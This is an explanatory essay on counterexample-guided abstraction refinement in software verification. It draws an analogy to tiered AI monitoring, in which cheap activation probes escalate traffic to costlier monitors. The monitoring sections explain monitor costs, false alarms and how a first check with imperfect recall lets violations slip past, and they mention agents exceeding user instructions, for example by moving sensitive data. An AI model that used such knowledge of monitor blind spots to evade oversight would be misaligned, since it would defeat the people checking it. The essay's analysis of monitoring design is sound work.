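# Counterexample-guided refinement as a template for tiered AI oversight

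## Why cheap checks come first, in software verification and in AI monitoring

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) checks that a program or chip design never does something forbidden. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gave a full account of the method in 2003. CEGAR first checks a small, simplified model of the system, then tests each alarm against the real system and adds detail to the model only where an alarm proved false. Companies that run large AI models use a similar arrangement, in which a cheap monitor reads all the traffic and passes a small share of it to an expensive one. No published work appears to apply CEGAR to AI oversight by name, so the likeness is only an analogy, and each part of it needs its own test. But both fields start with a less demanding check for the same reason, because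 checking everything thoroughly would take too many resources.

### States, runs and properties

CEGAR belongs to model checking, a branch of software and hardware verification that treats a system as a set of states joined by transitions. A state consists of the values of all the system's variables at one moment. A transition is a step the system can take from one state to another, and a run is a sequence of these steps from a starting state. A property specifies what the system must never do, or must always do, on every run. A run that breaks the property is a violation. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, the essay that accompanied their 2007 Turing Award for founding the field, sum up the "never" kind of property as "nothing bad happens". A model checker searches the states for a violation. If it finds one, it prints the run as a counterexample, so that engineers can see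 how the failure happens.

A toy system from the 2003 paper shows how this works. It has two counters, x and y, which can each hold a value from 0 to 3, and a reset signal that is on or off, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. The system starts with x at 0, y at 1 and the reset off. While the reset stays off, x climbs one step at a time until it equals y. Then x drops to 0 and y goes up by one, or returns to 0 if it was at 2. The reset can come on at any moment, and it sends both counters to 0 at the next step. With only 32 states, a computer or a person can follow every transition and establish that y never reaches 3.

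The number of states quickly becomes too large to check one by one. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis explain that n processes running side by side, each with m states, can have m^n combined states, and an n-bit counter has 2^n. They put the practical limit for listing states individually at about a million, and a 20-bit counter already has 1,048,576. The 2003 paper's largest test case was a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which are one-bit memory cells. Five hundred bits allow 2^500 combinations, a number with 151 digits.

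Researchers call this the state explosion problem, and it is unavoidable in the worst case. From the late 1980s, though, tools that stored whole sets of states as compact formulas handled certain designs with more than 10^120 states. Two such tools still failed on the Fujitsu design, but a prototype that used CEGAR found a subtle error in it.

### Two ways to simplify

An abstraction is a simplified model that lumps many states of the real system together. Suppose an engineer drops x from the toy system and keeps only y and the reset, which leaves eight states. Without x, the model doesn't record whether x has caught up with y, so at each step it has to allow y either to change or to stay the same. Every real run still has a counterpart in the small model, but the small model also has runs that the real system lacks. For example, y can stay at 1 forever in the small model, whereas in the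 real system it never stays at 1 for more than two states in a row.

An abstraction like this, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, is called an over-approximation. Some questions can be settled by checking it, with little computation. In the eight-state model, y still never reaches 3, and since that model includes a counterpart of every real run, y never reaches 3 in the real system either. Other checks produce false alarms. If we check whether y can stay at 1 for three states in a row, the small model produces a counterexample that no real run matches. Verification researchers call this a spurious counterexample.

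An under-approximation errs the other way, because it leaves out things that the real system can do. If the engineer keeps both counters but holds the reset off permanently, the model is a single loop of six states in which y cycles from 1 to 2 to 0 and back to 1. A check of that loop would confirm that y never goes straight from 1 to 0, but in the real system it does so whenever the reset comes on while y is 1, so the check misses a real violation. However, any violation found in an under-approximation is real, because each of its runs is also a run of the real system. Under-approximation may therefore be a good way to find bugs quickly, though it is a poor way to make sure that none are left.

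### What a monitor of an AI model reads

A model checker considers all the runs a system could have, usually before anyone relies on it, while an AI monitor judges actual exchanges as they arrive. The monitor can read users' prompts and the model's outputs. If the model works as an agent, the monitor can also read its tool calls, the commands by which it runs code, opens files or sends messages. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" too. It can also examine the activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes each piece of text.

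OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that together use all of these. One reviews the chain of thought, the actions and the conversation for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without authorization. Others check the activations for signs that harmful content is about to appear. Here, a violation is an exchange that actually breaks such a rule, whether the user or the model is at fault.

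The most capable monitor is often another large language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service. Its cheaper alternative is a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the only extra expense is running the probe. The paper puts the cost of its probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor's.

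Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its first generation of classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons added 23.7% to its computing bill. A stronger version, which judges each reply together with its prompt, cost 50% more than the first, which would be an overhead of about 36% on the original bill. Anthropic then used a probe to screen every exchange and sent the suspicious ones to stronger classifiers, which reduced the overhead to roughly 1%.

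A monitor that spends the same effort on every input will either waste resources on easy inputs or risk missing subtle cases, according to *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025). Whether a developer can afford to run a more thorough monitor on everything depends on its budget, which can change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports misalignment monitoring on all tool-using work in the model's external deployment, "with significant compute cost", so the company evidently thought the risk justified the expense. For misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, it kept a fast classifier in front of a slower reasoning model.

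### Alarms, misses and a trap in the vocabulary

The first check is the cheap monitor that reads all traffic, and the second check is the expensive one. Escalation means sending a case from the first check to the second, and passed traffic is everything the first check does not escalate. An alarm is a case that a check flags, and it is a false alarm if the case is not a violation. A miss is a violation that a check passes. Recall is the share of violations that a check flags, so a check that flags 90 out of 100 violations has a recall of 90%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations.

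Model checking and monitoring use the words "positive" and "negative" in opposite senses. In model checking, a positive result means that the property holds, so Clarke and colleagues call an erroneous counterexample, where the tool wrongly reports an error in a correct system, a "false negative". In monitoring, a positive result is a detection. The University of Texas lecture *Intrusion Detection*, on systems that watch computer networks for attacks, defines a false negative as an attack that goes undetected and a false positive as harmless behaviour classed as an attack. Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow the same convention for AI.

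| What happened | Term used here | In Clarke and colleagues | In monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check flags a case that contains no violation | false alarm | false negative | false positive |
| The check passes a case that contains a violation | miss | false positive | false negative |

The 2003 paper concludes that in its framework "there are no false positives", meaning that the framework rules out misses. Someone who works on monitors would take the phrase as a promise of no false alarms, which CEGAR does not offer.

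### What two checks cost

Let c1 be the cost of running the first check on one case, c2 the cost of the second check, and e the share of cases that the first check escalates. Every case incurs c1, and a share e of them incurs c2 as well, so on average

cost per case = c1 + e × c2.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day. The first check costs 0.01 units per exchange and escalates 5% of exchanges to the second check, which costs 1 unit each. The average cost per exchange is 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.06 units, compared with 1 unit if the second check ran on everything. The daily total falls from 1,000,000 units to 60,000, of which 10,000 go to the first check and 50,000 to the second. In a system like this, an operator who wants to save more should reduce the escalated share, e, because halving it saves 0.025 units per exchange, while making the first check free would save only 0.01.

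These figures are invented, but the formula matches a real case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's newer monitors, describes an intermediate design whose first check used about a third as much compute as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the second check's compute per case. The first check accounts for 77% of that total, the same share the paper reports. A probe later replaced this first check.

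At the other extreme, Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and got lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. With a probe that cheap, c1 is close to zero and the total cost is about e × c2. If cases are of similar length, Flash must have read only about one in fifty.

Suppose that 100 of the million exchanges are real violations, a base rate of one in 10,000. Even if the first check flags all 100, the other 49,900 of its 50,000 alarms are false, so only one alarm in 500 is real. This ratio is poor almost entirely because violations are rare, since the check flags just 5% of harmless exchanges. Axelsson made this argument about network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* in 2000. When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector is, and it has to be extremely low before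 most alarms are real. In the example, the first check could flag only about one harmless exchange in 10,000 if half its alarms were to be real.

This first check raises too many false alarms to be used alone. If every alarm led to a refusal, the service would turn away nearly 50,000 harmless requests a day. Anthropic considered it a drawback that its first classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, which would be 3,800 in a million. The second check makes the high alarm rate tolerable. An alarm from the first check uses some computing and perhaps causes a short delay, but the user gets a refusal only if the second check also flags the request. The operator can therefore set the first check to flag anything faintly suspicious.

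The cost formula cannot determine how suspicious an exchange must be for the first check to flag it, because the formula has no term for missed violations. If the first check raises 50,000 alarms, the day's total is 60,000 units whether those alarms include all 100 violations or only 60. In the second case, the other 40 violations never reach the second check, so improving that check would not help catch them.

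A model checker gets this saving without missing violations if its simplified model over-approximates the real system. The counterpart for a monitor would be a first check with 100% recall, meaning that it escalates every exchange containing a violation. A first check that flags everything meets this condition trivially, but it brings the cost to 1.01 per case, slightly more than having no first check at all. The hard part is to keep recall at 100% while the escalation rate e stays near 5%, and to have better evidence of that recall than an absence of complaints.

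## The refinement loop, step by step

CEGAR uses each false alarm to work out which detail its simplified model lacked. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues set out the method in a 2000 technical report, *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, three years before the journal version. They built on Robert Kurshan's localization reduction of 1994, which has the same outline. Kurshan's method keeps the variables closest to the property being checked and lets all the others take any value at any moment. When a counterexample is spurious, the method restores some of the missing variables. In 2015 CAV, the conference on computer-aided verification, gave its annual award jointly to the developers of both methods.

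Localization reduction must either keep a variable or drop it entirely. CEGAR can also keep partial information, such as whether x is smaller than y, without recording either value.

### From real states to abstract states

The abstraction function, h, assigns each real state to one abstract state. Veith (2012), in *Branching Time Model Checking and Abstraction*, gives two examples for a program with an integer variable. One replaces the number with its sign, giving three abstract states (negative, zero and positive). The other records only whether the number is even or odd. The more useful choice depends on the property being checked. Parity doesn't help to check that an account balance never falls below zero, but the sign does. In the eight-state model of the toy counters, h drops x, so it maps any four states that differ only in x to the same abstract state.

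The function h fixes the states of the abstract model, but the model also needs transitions. Clarke and colleagues use a rule called existential abstraction. The abstract model has a transition from one abstract state to another if at least one real state in the first has a transition to at least one real state in the second. In symbols,

a → b exactly when there are real states s and t with h(s) = a, h(t) = b and a transition from s to t.

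Starting states follow the same rule: an abstract state is a starting state if any of the real states in it is one.

Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Let h keep red and lump green and yellow together as "go". The abstract light can move from red to go because red leads to green, from go to red because yellow leads to red, and from go to go because green leads to yellow. A single real transition is enough to create an abstract one, so every real run has a counterpart in the abstract model. But the abstract light can also stay on go forever, which a real light can't do. Suppose the property is that the light always returns to red. The real light has this property, but checking the abstract light produces the spurious counterexample red, go, go, go and so on.

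The one restriction on h is that it must not merge states that the property distinguishes. If h put red and yellow in the same abstract state, the question of whether the light is red would have no definite answer in that state.

For a large design, even computing the abstract transitions exactly can take too long, so tools often apply the existential rule to each variable's behaviour separately and combine the results. This can add abstract transitions that the exact rule would leave out, but it never removes any. The added transitions can cause some extra false alarms, which the rest of the loop handles like any others.

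### The loop

CEGAR has three steps, and the second and third repeat.

In the first step, the tool builds an initial abstraction from the text of the program. It collects the elementary conditions that appear in the program and in the property, and it lumps two states together if every one of these conditions has the same answer in both. The toy counters' rules use four conditions: whether the reset is on, whether x equals y, whether x is less than y, and whether y is 2. Clarke and colleagues work this out for a version in which x and y run only from 0 to 2. The nine combinations of x and y then fall into five groups:

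| Combinations (x, y) | x = y? | x < y? | y = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,1) | yes | no | no |
| (0,1) | no | yes | no |
| (0,2), (1,2) | no | yes | yes |
| (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) | no | no | no |
| (2,2) | yes | no | yes |

Counting the reset as on or off, this gives 10 abstract states instead of 18. The grouping keeps the information that determines the program's next step and drops most of the rest. An abstraction that simplified x and y one at a time could not express "x is less than y" with so few states. Clarke and colleagues give an example of how restrictive that approach is. There are 262,144 ways to map nine combinations of two variables to four abstract states, and only 64 treat the variables separately.

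In the second step, a standard model checker searches the abstract model. If the property holds there, it holds for the real system too, and the loop ends. If the checker finds a counterexample, the tool replays it on the real system. If the replay reproduces the violation, the violation is real and the tool reports it.

If the counterexample is spurious, the tool goes on to the third step, where it splits one abstract state into smaller ones so that this counterexample can't occur again. It then returns to the second step and continues until the property holds in the abstract model or a counterexample proves real.

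For AI monitors, searching the abstract model corresponds to the first check, and replaying the counterexample corresponds to the second. The cost formula c1 + e × c2 has no term for the third step, refinement, because it treats the first check as fixed.

### Replaying an alarm

Clarke and colleagues explain the replay with a system that has a single variable, whose value runs from 1 to 12. The function h lumps the values together in threes, which gives four blocks:

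B₁ = {1, 2, 3}, B₂ = {4, 5, 6}, B₃ = {7, 8, 9}, B₄ = {10, 11, 12}.

Suppose the property forbids the values 10, 11 and 12. The model checker searches the four-state abstract model and reports a counterexample that runs from B₁ through B₂ and B₃ to B₄. To find out whether the real system can do this, the tool computes a set of real states for each block on the path. Let I be the set of real starting states, and let Img(S) be the set of all states that the real system can reach in one step from some state in S. Then

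S₁ = B₁ ∩ I

Sᵢ = Img(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ Bᵢ for each later block.

Each Sᵢ contains the states in which the real system could be after following the counterexample up to block i. The example gives these sets:

| Block on the path | Where the real system can be |
|---|---|
| B₁ | S₁ = {1, 2, 3} |
| B₂ | S₂ = {4, 5, 6} |
| B₃ | S₃ = {9} |
| B₄ | S₄ = ∅ (the empty set) |

All three states in B₁ are starting states, and together they lead to all three states in B₂. From B₂ the system can reach only state 9 in B₃. State 9 has no transition into B₄, so the last set is empty and the alarm is false.

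Clarke and colleagues prove that a counterexample is real if and only if none of the sets is empty. If a real run matches the counterexample, its states belong to the successive sets, so no set is empty. Conversely, if no set is empty, any state in the last set has a predecessor in the set before it, which has a predecessor in the set before that, and so on back to a starting state. Those states form a real run, which the tool can show to an engineer.

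The replay follows every matching run by tracking the set of real states those runs could reach at each step. If it picked only one state in each block, it might reach a dead end even though another choice would have led to a violation. If the set becomes empty, no real run matches the whole counterexample.

A path like this one is enough to refute a claim that something bad never happens. The traffic-light property instead requires something to keep happening, so a counterexample to it is a loop that the system could follow forever. The tool can't replay an endless run, so it needs a limit on how many times to go round the loop. One abstract loop may correspond to several real loops of different lengths, and if the tool kept going until the sets repeated, the number of rounds could grow exponentially. Clarke and colleagues show that k + 1 rounds are enough, where k is the number of real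 states in the smallest block on the loop. A run that visits a block of k states k + 1 times must visit one of them twice, and the stretch between those two visits is a real loop.

For the traffic light, the loop consists of the single abstract state go, which contains two real states, so the tool replays red followed by three rounds of go. The sets of real states it can reach at each step are {red}, {green}, {yellow} and then the empty set. The last set is empty because yellow leads only to red, so the alarm is false. To remove it, the tool has to separate green from yellow, which in a system this small restores the original.

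### What went wrong in block 3

The replay also shows where the counterexample fails. In the 12-state example, the last block the real system can reach along the path is B₃, which Clarke and colleagues call the failure state. It contains three states, each with a different role.

State 9 is a dead end because a real run can reach it but can't continue from it into B₄. State 7 is a "bad" state because it has a transition into B₄ but no real run reaches it. State 8 is irrelevant because no real run reaches it and it has no transition into B₄.

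The false alarm arose because h grouped states 9 and 7 together in B₃. The abstract model has a transition from B₂ to B₃ because of state 9, and one from B₃ to B₄ because of state 7, so it allows a single run to take both. In the real system, a run that takes the first transition reaches state 9, which has no transition to B₄.

The tool fixes this by putting 9 and 7 in different abstract states, for example by splitting B₃ into {9} and {7, 8}. By the existential rule, B₂ now has a transition to {9} but not to {7, 8}, and of these two states only {7, 8} has a transition to B₄. This removes the counterexample and any other alarm that depended on passing from B₂ through B₃ directly into B₄. The new model has five abstract states, compared with 12 real ones. The tool could also have grouped 8 with 9, since 8 has no transition into B₄.

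Refinement therefore requires only that the replay identify which states in one block were dead ends and which were bad. The rest of the model stays as coarse as it was.

### The smallest sufficient split

Separating two states is easy when there is only one variable, but with several there may be many ways to do it, and some produce much larger models than others. CEGAR groups the values of each variable, or of each small cluster of related variables, separately. To split a block, it has to split one or more of these groups, and each split cuts across the whole block, like a line drawn from one edge of a grid to the other.

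Clarke and colleagues give an example with two variables. In the failure state, v₁ can be 3, 4 or 5 and v₂ can be 7, 8 or 9, so the block contains nine real states:

| | v₁ = 3 | v₁ = 4 | v₁ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₂ = 7 | bad | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| v₂ = 8 | dead end | irrelevant | bad |
| v₂ = 9 | irrelevant | dead end | dead end |

One solution groups the v₁ values 3 and 4 but separates all three values of v₂. That gives two columns and three rows, or six abstract states, none of which contains both a dead end and a bad state. A better solution groups the v₁ values 4 and 5, and the v₂ values 7 and 9. It has only four abstract states, the fewest of any solution.

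Ideally, the tool would find the coarsest refinement, the one with the fewest abstract states, because a smaller model takes less computation to check in the next round. However, Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and such a method exists only if P = NP.

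Their proof starts from a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. The task is to divide the points into as few cliques as possible, where a clique is a group in which every point is joined to every other. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that this problem is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. Given any graph, the proof builds a grid with one row and one column for each point. A cell on the diagonal is bad. A cell off the diagonal is irrelevant if the graph joins its two points, and a dead end if it doesn't. Two columns can merge unless some row has a bad cell in one and a dead end in the other, which happens in this grid exactly when the graph doesn't join the two points. A set of columns can therefore merge into one only if their points form a clique. A few extra rows and columns prevent any rows from merging. A fast method for finding the coarsest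 refinement would then also solve the clique problem quickly.

The paper's example has six points. The graph joins 1, 2 and 3 to one another, and also joins 2 to 6, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 6. The smallest number of groups is three, for example {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, so the six columns can shrink to three.

The difficulty comes from the irrelevant states. In the six-point example, column 4 can merge with column 3 or with column 5, but columns 3 and 5 can't merge with each other. Merging 3 and 4 first rules out merging 4 and 5, and it may not become clear until much later whether that was a mistake. If the block contained no irrelevant states, two columns could merge only if they were identical, so there would be a single coarsest refinement and finding it would be quick.

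PolyRefine, the algorithm that Clarke and colleagues use in practice, makes every case easy by treating the irrelevant states as bad. It then keeps two values of a variable together only if their dead ends are in the same places. In the grid of nine states, the values 4 and 5 of v₁ each have a single dead end, in the row v₂ = 9, so they stay together and 3 becomes separate. Each of the three rows has a different pattern of dead ends, so PolyRefine separates them all. The result has six abstract states, while the minimum possible is four.

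PolyRefine always removes the false alarm that prompted it, and the model remains an over-approximation. Its only drawback is that the next model may be larger than necessary. Clarke and colleagues argue, without giving a full proof, that no fast method is likely to come reliably close to the smallest refinement. If they are right, any practical tool has to accept some unnecessary growth in the model at this step.

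### How well it worked

In 2003, Clarke and colleagues compared a prototype of CEGAR with an existing model checker, NuSMV. To make the comparison fairer, they ran NuSMV with cone-of-influence reduction, a standard simplification that deletes every variable that can't affect the property. This reduction is exact, so it causes no false alarms, but it can't remove a variable that has even a slight influence. They tested seven hardware designs, three of them industrial ones from the company Synopsys ("ind1" to "ind3"), on a 200 MHz computer with one gigabyte of memory.

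| Design | Variables | Removed by cone of influence | Abstracted by CEGAR | Seconds with cone of influence | Seconds with CEGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gigamax | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| guidance | 40 | 30 | 34–39 | 35 | 30 |
| waterpress | 6 | 0–1 | 4 | 273 | 170 |
| PCI bus | 50 | 4 | 12–13 | 2,343 | 546 |
| ind1 | 72 | 0 | 50 | 99 | 9 |
| ind2 | 101 | 0 | 84 | 486 | 33 |
| ind3 | 190 | 0 | 173 | 617 | 15 |

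CEGAR was faster on all seven designs. The gain was smallest on the guidance design, where cone-of-influence reduction had already removed 30 of the 40 variables. It was largest on ind3, where that reduction could remove none of the 190 variables. CEGAR abstracted 173 of them and finished about 41 times as fast. On the PCI bus design, which took longest, CEGAR needed less than a quarter of the time.

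The memory results are also good, though somewhat weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Clarke and colleagues write that their method needs an order of magnitude less memory during model checking, but their averages for each design show a saving that large only for waterpress, where the factor is about 39. For the other six designs, the factor is roughly 2 to 7. The table also omits how many refinements each design needed, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from the loop and how much from a well-chosen initial abstraction.

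The Fujitsu design, a multimedia processor, is the stronger evidence for the loop itself, since the two other model checkers failed on it altogether. The test concerned data transfer between the processor's parts. The prototype abstracted 144 of about 350 variables and needed three refinements. It found a previously unknown error, even though another team had already checked the design with a tool whose users restrict the search by hand.

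However, people had simplified the design considerably before the prototype's automatic method took over. The full description ran to about 61,500 lines of code. Leaving out three units that the test did not concern reduced the design to about 4,000 registers, and Fujitsu's engineers then removed the circuits that carry data, which left about 500. The prototype's results apply to the whole chip only if none of these cuts removed something that mattered.

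In *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking* (2002), Barner, Geist and Gringauze of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa implemented the algorithm of Clarke and colleagues and ran it on difficult problems from IBM's own design groups. They report results for it on seven properties of the "never" kind. It beat ordinary model checking on four of them, once by finishing in under a second where the ordinary checker ran out of memory. It ran out of memory on the other three, two of which the ordinary checker finished, in 599 and 1,943 seconds.

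The main trouble was the replay. The abstract model was small, but the replay has to compute the sets Sᵢ with all the variables of the real design, so it can run into the same state explosion that the abstraction was meant to avoid. Barner and colleagues' version puts the missing variables back a few at a time, so it can often expose a false alarm long before it reaches the full design. It also follows only some of the matching runs and backtracks at dead ends. With both changes, the method finished on all eight of their "never" properties, and the time for one problem fell from 14,211 seconds to 9.4.

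They also went back to Kurshan's simpler kind of abstraction, which keeps or drops whole variables. In their view, the more general kind needed more rounds of refinement and brought little benefit. This contradicts one of the advantages Clarke and colleagues claimed for CEGAR, but the two groups tested different designs, so the better kind of abstraction probably depends on the design.

The IBM results also depend on whether the property held. Six of the eight "never" properties did. On three of these, ordinary model checking ran out of memory, while the method with both changes finished each in under three minutes. On the other three, the method was about 1.8 to 5.6 times as fast as ordinary model checking. On the two that failed, it was about 2.6 and 1.8 times as fast. When a property holds, the loop can stop as soon as a small model is detailed enough to prove it. A property that fails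 usually takes many more refinements, and the tool can report the violation only after replaying it on the full design.

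## Why a pass from the coarse model can be trusted

CEGAR replays every alarm on the real system but never double-checks a pass. A theorem justifies this. Its premises are easy to meet for a chip design but much harder for ordinary software, and many software tools are deliberately built in ways that violate them.

### Simulation and the soundness theorem

An abstract model simulates a real system if it can match every step the real system takes. Clarke and colleagues make this precise by pairing real states with abstract states. The pairing has to meet three conditions:

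- Every real starting state has a partner that is a starting state of the abstract model.
- The two states in a pair agree on every basic fact that the property mentions, such as whether a light is red.
- If a real state s has a transition to t, then any partner of s has a transition to some partner of t.

If the abstract model simulates the real system, then by the theorem any property about all runs that holds in the abstract model also holds in the real system. This makes the check sound, meaning that any system it passes is free of violations.

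Existential abstraction meets the conditions almost by construction. When each real state s is paired with its abstract state h(s), the rules for abstract transitions and starting states ensure the first and third conditions. The second holds as long as h never merges states that the property distinguishes.

Every run of the real system has a matching run in the abstract model, obtained by replacing each real state with its abstract state. The result is a valid abstract run because every real starting state maps to an abstract starting state and every real transition has an abstract counterpart. The two runs agree at every step on the facts used to state the property, so if the real run violated the property, the abstract run would too. The model checker searched the whole abstract model and found no such run, so the real system has no violation.

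Properties can also be nested, as in "on every run, the system always returns to a state from which every run is safe". Clarke, Grumberg and Long prove the theorem for nested properties in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, working outwards from the smallest parts of each property. Basic facts carry over from an abstract state to the real states in it. If two claims carry over, so do the claims that both are true and that at least one is true. For claims about every run, the proof again uses the fact that every real run has an abstract counterpart.

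### Errors in one direction only

The theorem rules out only one combination, a pass in the abstract model and a violation in the real system. The traffic light that lumps green and yellow together as "go" shows the other three. "Never red for two steps in a row" holds for both the abstract light and the real one, because the abstract light has no transition from red to red. "Never on go for two steps in a row" fails for both, because the real light goes from green to yellow. "Always returns to red" fails only for the abstract light, which could stay on go forever, and this is the false alarm from the last section.

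A pass can still be trusted if the tool uses an even cruder model. If one model simulates the real system and a second model simulates the first, then the second also simulates the real system. So a tool can safely take the shortcut of simplifying each variable separately.

A variant of an example from Clarke and colleagues shows how that shortcut can cause a false alarm. A traffic light can wait on any colour before moving to the next. A car can be driving at the next step only if the light is green now. The property that the car never drives on red holds because green can't lead straight to red.

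Suppose the tool merges green and yellow into one state, go. If it applies the existential rule to the light and the car jointly, the property still passes. The car can drive only on transitions from green, and the light turns red only on transitions from yellow, so no single transition does both. If the tool simplifies the light and the car separately, it records that go can lead to red and that the car may drive after go. Combining the two produces a car that drives on red, which a replay would show to be a false alarm.

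### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers claims about every run, but not claims that some run exists, because the abstraction may have added that run. For example, the abstract light can stay on go for three steps, but the real light can't. Some properties that engineers care about require a run to exist. "An operator can always bring the machine back to its starting state" means that from every state some run leads back, so a pass from an over-approximation is no evidence for it.

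Negation can turn a claim about every run into a claim about some run. For example, "not every run reaches red" means that some run never reaches red. Clarke and colleagues therefore allow "not" only in front of basic facts, as in "the light is not red".

Some abstractions preserve both kinds of claim. Clarke, Grumberg and Long show that an abstraction does so if swapping a value for another in the same group never makes a difference to any of the program's basic operations. In their experience, though, abstractions that meet this condition simplify very little.

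The restriction on h also matters because breaking it can make the check miss a violation. For example, a faulty light that starts on red and then alternates between green and yellow forever violates the property that the light always returns to red. If h merges red and yellow into "stop", the abstract light alternates between stop and green. If the model checker then counts stop as red because one of its states is red, the abstract light seems to return to red at every other step, and the faulty light passes the check.

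CEGAR avoids this problem because its first abstraction respects the restriction and refinement only splits groups. Clarke, Grumberg and Long instead state the property in terms of the abstract values and translate the result back. A pass for "the light always returns to stop" then means only that the real light always returns to red or yellow. This is true of the faulty light, but it is a weaker claim than the engineer wanted.

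### Three premises

The first premise is that the tool has an exact description of the system's transitions. The proof still holds if the abstract model has extra transitions, but a single missing one can invalidate it, and only someone who knows all the real transitions can be sure that none is missing. The design of a chip or a self-contained program specifies them. Clarke, Grumberg and Long build the abstract model directly from the program text, without constructing the full system. One of their examples is a short program that loops through the digits of a binary number to compute whether it contains an odd number of ones. Four formulas, one for each way of getting from one control point to the next, describe everything the program can do with any input.

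The second premise is that the property is defined on the system's states. In every state of the toy counters, y either equals 3 or doesn't, so the property can have the same value in a real state and its abstract partner. If people have to judge violations case by case, there may be no definite value to compare between the two states.

The third premise is that the abstraction covers all of the system's behaviour, not just a sample. Suppose an engineer watches a traffic light for a week and builds a model from the changes she sees. Ambulances can switch this light from green straight to red, but none came by that week. Her model lacks that transition, so the property that yellow always comes before red passes, even though the real light can violate it. Watching for longer would make such a miss less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

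A classifier that learns from examples fails the third premise and usually the other two, so this theorem gives no support to its passes.

### How practical tools weaken the guarantee

The first premise is harder to satisfy for ordinary software because programs call code that the verification tool can't see. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002) presented BLAST in *Lazy Abstraction*. The tool checks C programs with a faster version of the refinement loop. They prove that if the algorithm stops without finding an error, it has covered every state the program can reach, and none of them is an error state. They ran BLAST on device drivers for Linux and Windows NT. One rule they checked concerned locks, which stop two parts of a system from using the same data at once. A driver must not take a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold.

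The drivers called library functions that BLAST had no information about. Henzinger and colleagues made "an optimistic assumption" that these functions don't change any of the facts BLAST tracks. Suppose a driver takes a lock, calls an unknown function that releases it, and then releases the lock again. The second release breaks the rule, but in BLAST's model the driver still holds the lock at that point, so the check passes.

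The sound choice would be to assume that an unknown function might leave the lock in either state. BLAST could then raise a false alarm whenever a driver called a harmless function while holding a lock. For arithmetic, Henzinger and colleagues did make the sound choice. BLAST's logic couldn't express integer multiplication, so they replaced it with a function with unspecified results. This can add runs to the model but never removes any, so it can't make BLAST miss a bug.

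Two other simplifications limited what a pass meant. BLAST assumed that adding a number to a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) never moves it to a different object. In real C programs it can, and this causes serious bugs. BLAST also checked each driver against a hand-built model of the operating system. The model started the driver, called its functions in a loop and then unloaded it, so the check did not cover violations that required a different order of calls.

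*In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, describes choices like these as normal. They knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that didn't make unsound choices on purpose. They call an analysis "soundy" if it over-approximates most features of a programming language but deliberately under-approximates a few that experts know to be difficult.

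One such feature is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code. A sound analysis would have to assume that the text could do almost anything. The model would then allow so much behaviour that the results would be useless, and often too slow to compute. A practical tool may therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. This is a large omission, since almost all large JavaScript programs use `eval`. Java has a similar feature called reflection, and Livshits and colleagues warn that ignoring it can leave most of a large program out of the analysis.

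They accept the practice because a bug finder or a code editor can be useful without catching everything. But they complain that papers often mention the omissions only in passing, so readers take the analysis to be sound. They want researchers to state what their tools ignore and measure how much it matters.

Smaragdakis (2016), who also co-wrote the manifesto, points out that "sound" has opposite meanings in two neighbouring fields. A static analysis, which examines a program without running it, is sound if it catches all bugs. A dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs, is usually called sound if it warns only of true bugs. The theorem behind CEGAR guarantees soundness in the static sense.

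### How often a pass is wrong

The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, tests tools on programs for which the organizers already have an expected answer. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report the latest results. The C part of the competition had 36,402 tasks, each consisting of a program and a property. A tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task to report that the property holds or that the program violates it, and it could also give no answer. These are the three highest-ranked tools overall:

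| Tool | Tasks solved | Wrong passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 3 | 7 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 0 | 4 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 3 | 2 |

UAutomizer and CPAchecker both use CEGAR. UAutomizer's three wrong passes compare with 11,686 correct ones, so roughly one pass in 4,000 was wrong.

Wrong passes were more common for some kinds of program. In the category for concurrent programs, which do several things at once, SV-COMP (2026) lists 604 programs that contain a violation. The winner, Deagle, wrongly passed three of them, and the third-placed tool, iekke, wrongly passed 22, or 3.6%. JBMC, the winner on the 1,731 Java tasks, gave 13 wrong passes.

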